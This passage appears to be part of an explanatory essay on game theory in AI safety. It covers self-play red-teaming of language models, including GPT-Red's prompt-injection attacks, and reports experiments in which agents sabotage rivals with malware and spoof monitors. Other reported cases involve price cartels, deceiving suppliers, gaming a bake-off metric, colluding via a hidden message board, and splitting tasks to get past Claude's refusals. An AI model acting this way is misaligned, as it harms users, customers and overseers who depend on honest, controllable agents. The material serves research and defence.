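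Self-play can also reduce exploitability without such help. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an agent learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Attackers trained against an early version won about 1.0 units per round, while those trained against later versions won about 0.25. These figures are only lower bounds on exploitability, so a stronger attacker might win more against the later versions.

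### Self-RedTeam

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, and people then get past the training by disguising those requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

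1. The program draws a batch of requests, half harmful and half harmless.
2. As attacker, the model rewrites half of each kind. It makes harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look harmful.
3. As defender, the model answers every request, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A separate judge model labels whether each request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
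5. The program computes rewards for both roles and updates the model.

Let h be the size of the reward for avoiding harm and f the size of the reward for refusing only when appropriate. The defender's main reward is as follows, and the attacker's is its negative.

| | Refuses | Answers safely | Answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Harmless request | h − f | h + f | f − h |

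Without the harmless requests, the defender could earn the most by refusing everything.

This part of the game is zero-sum, but the full game isn't, because both roles also earn a reward for laying out their reasoning in the right format, and the attacker earns another for rewrites that stay as harmful or harmless as the original. The players' combined reward is positive if both meet these conditions and negative if neither does.

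Self-play training made the models harder to attack. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, a standard test set, before training and 37.2% after. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of requests, lowered the rate to 50.5%. The self-play model still answered 96.9% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 99.2%. Self-play also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker's most common tactic appeared in no more than 30%.

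At an equilibrium of the kind Liu and colleagues describe, no attack would succeed. By the end of training, the defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's requests, but attackers from outside the training succeeded more often. PAIR, an automated method that keeps revising a request until it works, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

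### Is an equilibrium defender always safe?

Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified version of the game in which each answer gets a reward between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer gets exactly −1 and a safe one gets at least 0. They prove that in any Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible request, assuming that a plain refusal counts as safe but unhelpful and scores 0.

The proof is by contradiction.

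1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some request y.
2. An attacker who always sends y holds the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1.
3. A defender who refuses everything would get at least 0 against the same attacker, so the defender could gain by switching. This contradicts the assumption that the policies were in equilibrium.

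The last step of the proof depends on the premise about refusals. In the training rewards, refusing a harmless request earns h − f, which is negative if f is larger than h. An unsafe answer to that request would then score higher than a refusal, and the proof would fail.

One could repair the proof by replacing the defender who refuses everything with one who always responds correctly and so earns h + f on every request. But this assumes the defender can see through every disguise, whereas any model can learn to refuse everything.

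Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards for format and faithful rewriting are not part of the zero-sum payoff. They suggest treating these rewards as limits on which policies the players may use, and they state that the theorem still applies "verbatim". But one limit forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. The proof uses a defender who refuses everything, which this limit rules out, so it no longer works as written.

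The guarantee is also weaker if the defender's answers are random, as a language model's usually are. Suppose the attacker sends only one request, and the defender gives its best response, a refusal worth 0. To a second request, which the attacker never sends, the defender would give a safe answer worth 1 half of the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 otherwise. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the second request, because the average there is also 0, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to a request it never receives. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer the second request unsafely half of the time.

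Even where the theorem holds, "safe" means whatever the judge model labels safe, and the theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap for random answers by using a stricter solution, the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every request, including those the attacker never sends. If every request has some response worth at least 0, then every response the defender might give is also worth at least 0, because the defender would do better to replace any response worth less.

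A defender that responds optimally to every request is safe no matter who sends them, so this argument doesn't depend on the attacker. The attacker is useful in training because nobody can check every request, and it finds ones that the defender gets wrong.

MAGIC uses separate models for the two roles because Wen and colleagues argue that training one model towards opposite goals makes the updates conflict. Ordinary models often refuse to write attacks, so the attacker first learns from examples covering 20 rewriting strategies. The two models then take turns training, starting with the defender, and one is frozen while the other trains, so each stage is a single-agent problem.

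The defender's reward, R_D, has the same structure as in Self-RedTeam. The attacker gets −R_D + b for the right format and −R_D − b for the wrong one. The two rewards therefore sum to b or −b instead of 0.

This departure is mild, because the defender can't affect the attacker's format. Subtracting the attacker's bonus from the defender's reward would make the game zero-sum again without changing what either player should do. But a real attacker, unlike the equilibrium attacker, will ignore the bonus, and could lower the defender's reward by up to 2b more by ignoring the format. In Self-RedTeam, the defender has a format reward too, and a clever request might cause it to break the format, so its game can't always be made zero-sum in this way.

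Wen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several automated attack methods, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack method | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| AutoDAN-turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |

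On one fixed set of disguised requests, MAGIC reduced harmful answers from 36.5% to 2.3%. The model that judged this test had also supplied the training rewards, so the table is better evidence. As in Go, the defended model did much better against a fixed set of attacks than against attackers who could adapt.

A comparison with simpler versions of the method suggests that the adapting attacker mainly prevents unnecessary refusals. On WildJailbreak's harmful requests, the defender trained with the full method gave harmful answers 19.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for defenders trained against a frozen attacker or with no attacker. But it also answered 96.8% of the harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 91.6% for the defender trained against a frozen attacker and 49.6% for the one trained with no attacker. On another test of harmless requests, the defender trained against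 a frozen attacker again refused more often than the one trained with the full method.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, report larger gains from another attacker–defender method, AdvGame. In their tests on a Qwen model, PAIR succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original model, 37.2% after Self-RedTeam training, and 7.2% after AdvGame training. GCG, which searches for effective strings of characters, succeeded slightly more often after AdvGame (25.3%) than after Self-RedTeam (23.4%).

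### GPT-Red

OpenAI applied the idea with much more compute. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four processors, while the training in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used about as much compute as OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs for its production models. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, specialises in prompt injection. Each round of training goes roughly as follows.

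1. The program picks a task, one of many defender models, a place to insert an attack, and a goal for the attacker. The place might be a web page or an email that the defender will read during the task.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender as often as its budget allows, and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker a reward of 0 if it has broken the rules, such as by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
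4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The program rewards the attacker for achieving its goal and the defender for resisting and finishing its task, then updates both.

Wallace and colleagues describe these rewards as "typically asymmetric". In a simplified example, each side gets 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Their rewards add up to 1 unless the attack fails and the defender doesn't finish the task, in which case both get 0. The attacker gains nothing by merely disrupting the defender's work, which would count as a win in a zero-sum game. Defenders trained this way get practice against thieves and hijackers, but less against a saboteur who only wants them to fail. Some of the simpler training tasks did use symmetric rewards.

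In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. Attacks it found against one of nine defenders often failed against the others. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, old or new, so there was little sign of cycling.

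GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers had in a 2025 prompt-injection competition. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, the company's newest model at the time. In a replica of the competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one class of difficult attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, whose training had not included attacks from such a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks humans had written for the competition. It resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks in tests with held-out types of task and unusually strong attacks.

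These large improvements measure how GPT-5.6 does against GPT-Red, the attacker that helped to train it. Because GPT-Red could adapt by testing drafts on GPT-5.6, this is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. The Go experiments went further, with a new attacker trained against each finished defender. A similar test of GPT-5.6 would give a better estimate of its exploitability. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

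### Players with limited computing power

Players rely on training because neither can compute its best policy. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask what happens if a more capable AI can advise such players. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a one-turn zero-sum game. Both know the payoffs but may be unable to compute a maximin policy. The AI can't tell which of them is asking, so any advice it gives is available to both.

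If the advice always lets the defender find her best policy, then it provably also always lets the attacker find his. This holds when the game has no exact ties of certain kinds, as is true of almost all games, and the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender and can solve systems of linear equations.

The reason is that finding one player's best policy does most of the work of finding the other's. Take a turn of the two-door game, where a meeting at the left door is worth 0.9 × 0.760 = 0.684 to the runner. If the AI tells the runner to go left with probability 0.760, the blocker only has to find the probability q of guarding left that makes both doors equally good for the runner:

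0.684q + (1 − q) = q

This gives q = 0.760. In a larger game, the attacker has to solve a system of such equations, which a computer can split into many parts and solve in parallel. Finding a maximin policy without the advice means solving a linear program, which computer scientists conjecture can't be split up in the same way. If the conjecture is false, the attacker may not need the advice.

A defender who follows the advice still gets at least the value of the game, and loses only what she might have gained from the attacker's mistakes. She is worse off if she doesn't follow it, because she may now face a better attacker.

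Mattsson and colleagues also consider advice about facts that neither player knows. Suppose a treasure is in one of two places, both players choose where to look, and they share it if both find it. If neither finds it, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player averages 1/2. Telling only the defender where the treasure is would raise her average to 3/4, but telling both players leaves it at 1/2. In some other games, the AI can help the defender by publicly revealing only the facts that matter to her choice and not those that matter to the attacker's.

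Outside zero-sum games, an AI adviser that wants to help a defender can leave her worse off. In one example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack, which gives her a payoff of 2. If the AI can prove her strength, it will do so when she is strong, which deters the attacker. But the attacker can then infer from the AI's silence that she is weak, and he makes a major attack. Her average payoff falls to −3.5.

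Private advice can also hurt the player who receives it. In another example, a defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. A wrong guess would lower her payoff so much that she declines, and the attacker's best reply to that gives her a payoff of 3. If the attacker knows that an AI will tell her the fact, he prepares for a correct guess instead, and she gets only 2. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where extra private information never lowers the payoff a player can guarantee.

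## Agents that obstruct each other without opposed goals

Researchers trained the attackers in the Go and language-model experiments to make another system fail. But AI agents can also sabotage each other without being asked to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents with ordinary programming tasks did so to protect their own work.

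### Three copies of one model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). It instructed each copy to rewrite the same Python backend, located on a fourth machine, in a different language from the other two. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for every model it tested and observed each one for four hours.

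All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They defended their own work and sabotaged the others' with increasingly aggressive malware. Agents disabled each other's accounts, planted malicious code disguised as somebody else's, and wrote scripts that kept shutting down a rival's programs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its version report the wrong language, so that a rival's monitoring program would mistake it for the rival's own.

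Anthropic sorted the runs into three outcomes. In some, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. Others ended in a truce, meaning that all but one agent gave up or all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

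In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions. They wrote apologies in the shared code, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity but "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a hidden background program.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving anything, and in some runs an agent won by force, then undid its lockout and agreed to a truce. More capable models can also take forceful action sooner.

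Because the researchers set up the conflict, the experiment doesn't show how common such conflicts are. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but most agents today don't work with two others that have contradictory orders and can lock each other out.

### Comparing the experiment with the zero-sum model

The agents' goals were incompatible but not opposed. An agent that has to produce a Go version has no reason to prevent a Rust version from existing somewhere else. If each agent had had its own copy of the backend, all three could have succeeded. An agent trying to make another fail would have sabotaged the other agent's separate copy too.

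The payoffs also don't add up to a constant. Suppose an agent gets 1 if the backend ends up in its language and 0 otherwise. The three payoffs add up to 1 if one of them wins, but to 0 if the conflict leaves no working backend. One copy of Mythos Preview cited the risk of an "infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the system customers use). All three agents had a reason to avoid that outcome, so a truce could benefit all of them.

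The agents had much less information than the model assumes. At first they didn't know they had rivals, and later they hid their programs from each other. No one could have listed their possible moves, because each agent could write any software it wanted. A model of attack and defence would probably also have left out the moves that ended many of the fights, such as leaving an apology or calling a human.

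The agents didn't know each other's rewards either. They mistook agents with their own tasks for enemies, like the runner that strikes first because it is certain it faces a blocker. They could have guessed better, because each agent faced copies of itself doing the same kind of job. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated the most because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

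An agent that wrongly assumes a zero-sum game may find it hard to correct the mistake. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player should ignore any claim from its opponent that it can't check, because the opponent gains only by misleading it. An agent that followed this rule would dismiss an offer of a truce as a trick.

### Bargaining over the backend

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a "bake-off", a contest to see which language's version performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. It warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded.

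A small example shows why the weaker agents might agree to this. Suppose only 40% of fights leave a working backend, and the Rust agent wins 60% of those while each of the others wins 20%. Fighting then gives the Rust agent a 24% chance of winning with a working backend, and each of the others an 8% chance. If the Rust agent has an 80% chance of winning the contest and the others have 10% each, all three do better by holding the contest.

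The agents would still disagree about which truce to choose. If they asked a human with no preference among the languages to decide, each agent would have a one-in-three chance of getting its language. The Rust agent therefore prefers the contest, and the other two prefer the human. The coco decomposition separates this same mixture of shared and opposed interests.

A truce is harder to reach when fighting does less damage. If 90% of fights left a working backend, fighting would be worth 0.54 to the Rust agent, so it would refuse to ask the human. Fighting would be worth 0.18 to each of the other agents, so they would refuse the contest.

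The contest also led two agents to give up what their users had asked for, so a truce is not always a success for the users. Anthropic regards this as a drawback of autonomy, since agents that can make their own settlements are harder for people to oversee and correct.

### Adding a third player

The experiment had three agents, and the number of agents matters even in zero-sum games. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that designers can build a strong agent for a two-player zero-sum game without considering who the opponent will be, because the minimax guarantee holds against any opponent. The guarantee no longer holds when there are three players.

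Suppose each of three agents secretly names one of the other two. If two of them name each other, they each gain 1/2 and the third loses 1. Otherwise, nobody gains or loses. The payoffs add up to zero in every case.

The game is symmetric among the three agents, but if two of them name each other, the third loses 1 whatever it does. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, each player can guarantee itself 0. An agent here can still treat the other two as a single opponent and compute a maximin policy, but that policy guarantees only −1, the worst payoff in the game.

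The game also has no single value. Any two agents naming each other is an equilibrium, and agent 1 gets 1/2 in the two pairings that include it and −1 in the third. The equilibria aren't interchangeable either. If agent 1 names agent 2, agent 2 names agent 3, and agent 3 names agent 1, each agent's choice is part of some equilibrium, but all three get 0, and each could have gained by instead naming the agent that named it.

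Alliances can also be unstable if agents can make side payments, because whatever two agents agree, the third can always offer one of them more. If agents 1 and 2 have agreed to name each other, agent 3 can offer agent 1 0.2 to name it instead. Agent 1 would then end up with 0.7 instead of 0.5, and agent 3 with 0.3 instead of −1. Agent 2 would now stand to lose 1, so it would have a reason to make a better offer.

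Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and receives whatever the other two lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, we can add a court that collects the prisoners' losses as fines. The payoffs below are for the first prisoner, the second prisoner and the court.

| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner cooperates | −1, −1, 2 | −5, 0, 5 |
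| First prisoner defects | 0, −5, 5 | −3, −3, 6 |

With the court as a third player, the payoffs add up to zero, but the prisoners' dilemma is unchanged. Three-player zero-sum games therefore have all the difficulties of two-player general-sum games, and finding an equilibrium in them is at least as hard. The two prisoners can also gain together at the court's expense, which can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

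### Price wars and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has created a market where agents can gain in this way. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. TechFeed reports that they can email each other, trade and send money, and that in the July 2026 round they knew their rivals were AIs but not which models.

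The scoring makes the Arena a mixed-motive game, since a model gains nothing from a rival's losses unless those losses bring it more business. With two models and a prize for the larger balance, the game would be zero-sum. A model would then have reason to lose $50 by selling drinks below cost if this took $80 from its rival. Under the Arena's actual scoring, doing so would just lower the model's score by $50.

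Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of an attempted cartel. The models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose 30 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, splitting equally if prices are tied. At $2.15, each of the three models sells 10 bottles and makes $6.50 a day. If Sol charges $2.14, it sells all 30 bottles and makes $19.20, while the others make nothing. If the others respond with a price war that brings every price down to $1.60, each model makes $1 a day. The models' combined daily profit falls from $19.50 to $3, and customers save $16.50.

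Undercutting earns Sol an extra $12.70 on the first day, but each day of the price war that follows costs it $5.50 compared with the agreement, so the gain is gone by the third day of the war. With a discount factor above about 0.70, a model does better to keep the agreement if its rivals would respond to undercutting with a permanent price war. If they are slow to detect the undercutting or end the price war early, breaking the agreement can be profitable.

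In the July round, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which reports on a post by Andon Labs. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. It finished with about $7,000, compared with $7,400 for Sol and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed.

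Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published the same month, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". These findings are compatible if the model's conduct depends heavily on the setting, and the Arena has rivals and a profit target.

Collusion also varies between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a round in which Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but that explains only part of the difference, because its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double after adjusting for email volume.

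By contrast, none of the three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded, but all of them deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The table gives their average final balances over six solo runs and four Arena games.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
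|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three models made less money with rivals at the same location, and their combined balance was 22% lower. The small gap between the last two models in the Arena is weak evidence that one is better than the other, because there were only four games.

Agents can collude without being encouraged to. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of identical goods set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. If the sellers have equal costs and play once, competition should push prices down to about cost. Anthropic told each agent to maximise its own profit and gave the group a private channel. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices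 to the penny by watching a public list.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate between agents whose goals differ but overlap. *Collusion* is cooperation when people want the agents to compete.

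They define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that isn't Pareto-efficient, meaning some agent could do better without any other doing worse. This covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing, as well as a fight that leaves no working backend.

A zero-sum game can't contain conflict in this sense, because every outcome is Pareto-efficient. It can model which agent would win a fight, but not the losses both would suffer by fighting.

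Agents can come into conflict without being hostile. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. To get their own jobs accepted, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Every agent would have been better off if they had all sent requests less often, but an agent that held back alone would have lost its place.

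Similar agents can still obstruct each other, because similarity can make their choices match without making them cooperative. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument for cooperating with a copy of yourself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The copy will probably choose as you do, so if you cooperate, it probably will too. But when Anthropic had agents play a repeated version with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

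If several agents share a goal, a modeller can treat them as one player in a two-player zero-sum game and apply the minimax theorem to the team. This leaves out miscoordination, because it assumes that the team's members always coordinate their actions.

Suppose the two-door game has two blockers. If one guards each door, the runner gets 0. But if the blockers are identical copies that choose separately, they have no way to decide who goes where, and each guards left with the same probability q. A runner who goes right gets through only if both blockers are on the left, so the expected payoff is q². A runner who always goes left gets through on a given turn with probability s = (1 − q)², for a discounted payoff of s/(0.1 + 0.9s). The blockers do best by making these two payoffs equal, which happens at q ≈ 0.70 and gives the runner about 0.49. The second blocker therefore reduces the runner's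 payoff from 0.76 to 0.49, but a two-player model that merges the blockers into one player would predict 0.

Real agents have similar trouble. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on US driving rules and another on Indian rules. The two sets of rules require drivers to move to opposite sides of the road for emergency vehicles. Each model followed a rule that works well when everybody follows it, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

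Collusion is always against somebody, so a zero-sum model can't represent a cartel unless it includes the customers. The modeller must either add the customers as a third player or merge the sellers into one player, which assumes that the cartel already exists. Hammond and colleagues describe studies of German petrol stations, where the spread of price-setting algorithms raised margins by 28% in duopolies. Their definition of collusion also includes agents that help each other get past a safety check, where the third party is the people who rely on the check. They warn that debate and adversarial training could fail through this kind of collusion, because both depend on the agents not cooperating.

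### Agents that others can exploit

Many of these failures would be less likely if every agent were honest and slow to take offence, but some opponents really are hostile. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude in a cyber espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave those to other copies of Claude, which helped because each saw only its own part.

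Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 then behaved better in Vending-Bench 2, the single-player test, where Andon Labs found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct. But it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The table gives the final balances from the system card at two reasoning-effort settings.

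| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 sent more than $9,000 in one run to a seller of an overpriced "membership", and that it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated. Some of its poor results had nothing to do with exploitation. It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price when sales stopped.

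The system card also reports that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, although added safeguards closed the gap in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* suggests that removing the training probably caused the lower robustness too.

Training against adversaries may encourage dishonesty. In a zero-sum game, the opponent only wants the agent to lose, so the agent has no relationship to protect and loses nothing by lying successfully. An agent that has practised mainly against such opponents may also lie to ordinary suppliers and customers. This is only a possible explanation, because Anthropic removed the business training and the robustness training together. The comparison therefore can't show which of them did the harm, and the two AI models also differ in other ways.

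Anderson makes a stronger claim than the system card does. He links the robustness training to lying, cartels and threats in the Arena, and writes that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed that training. The card's account concerns Vending-Bench 2 and doesn't mention cartels. Opus 4.8 still formed cartels in a third of Andon Labs' other simulations, so collusion, at least, doesn't seem to depend entirely on the robustness training.

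Training agents only to cooperate has its own dangers. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The agents had set up a hidden message board where they shared methods of attack, and one agent said it had reason to continue because its peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction was an important reason they deferred to each other. Anderson cautions that many details are unclear, and that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals.

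So developers want agents that resist manipulation without treating everyone as an enemy, and Anthropic tested two of the skills this requires. In one experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing contradictions. As that scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

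The other experiment rewarded agents for trusting each other. Four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one. Each agent also knew some facts that the others didn't, and these pointed to the right option when combined. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

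Making an agent more suspicious in general would help with the lying scout but hurt in the group decision, where the agents need to believe a lone dissenter. Anthropic argues that people balance suspicion and trust partly through institutions such as courts, peer review and reputation, which penalize lying and give a lone witness a hearing. AI agents mostly lack these institutions when they meet, so they have to judge each stranger by its behaviour alone.
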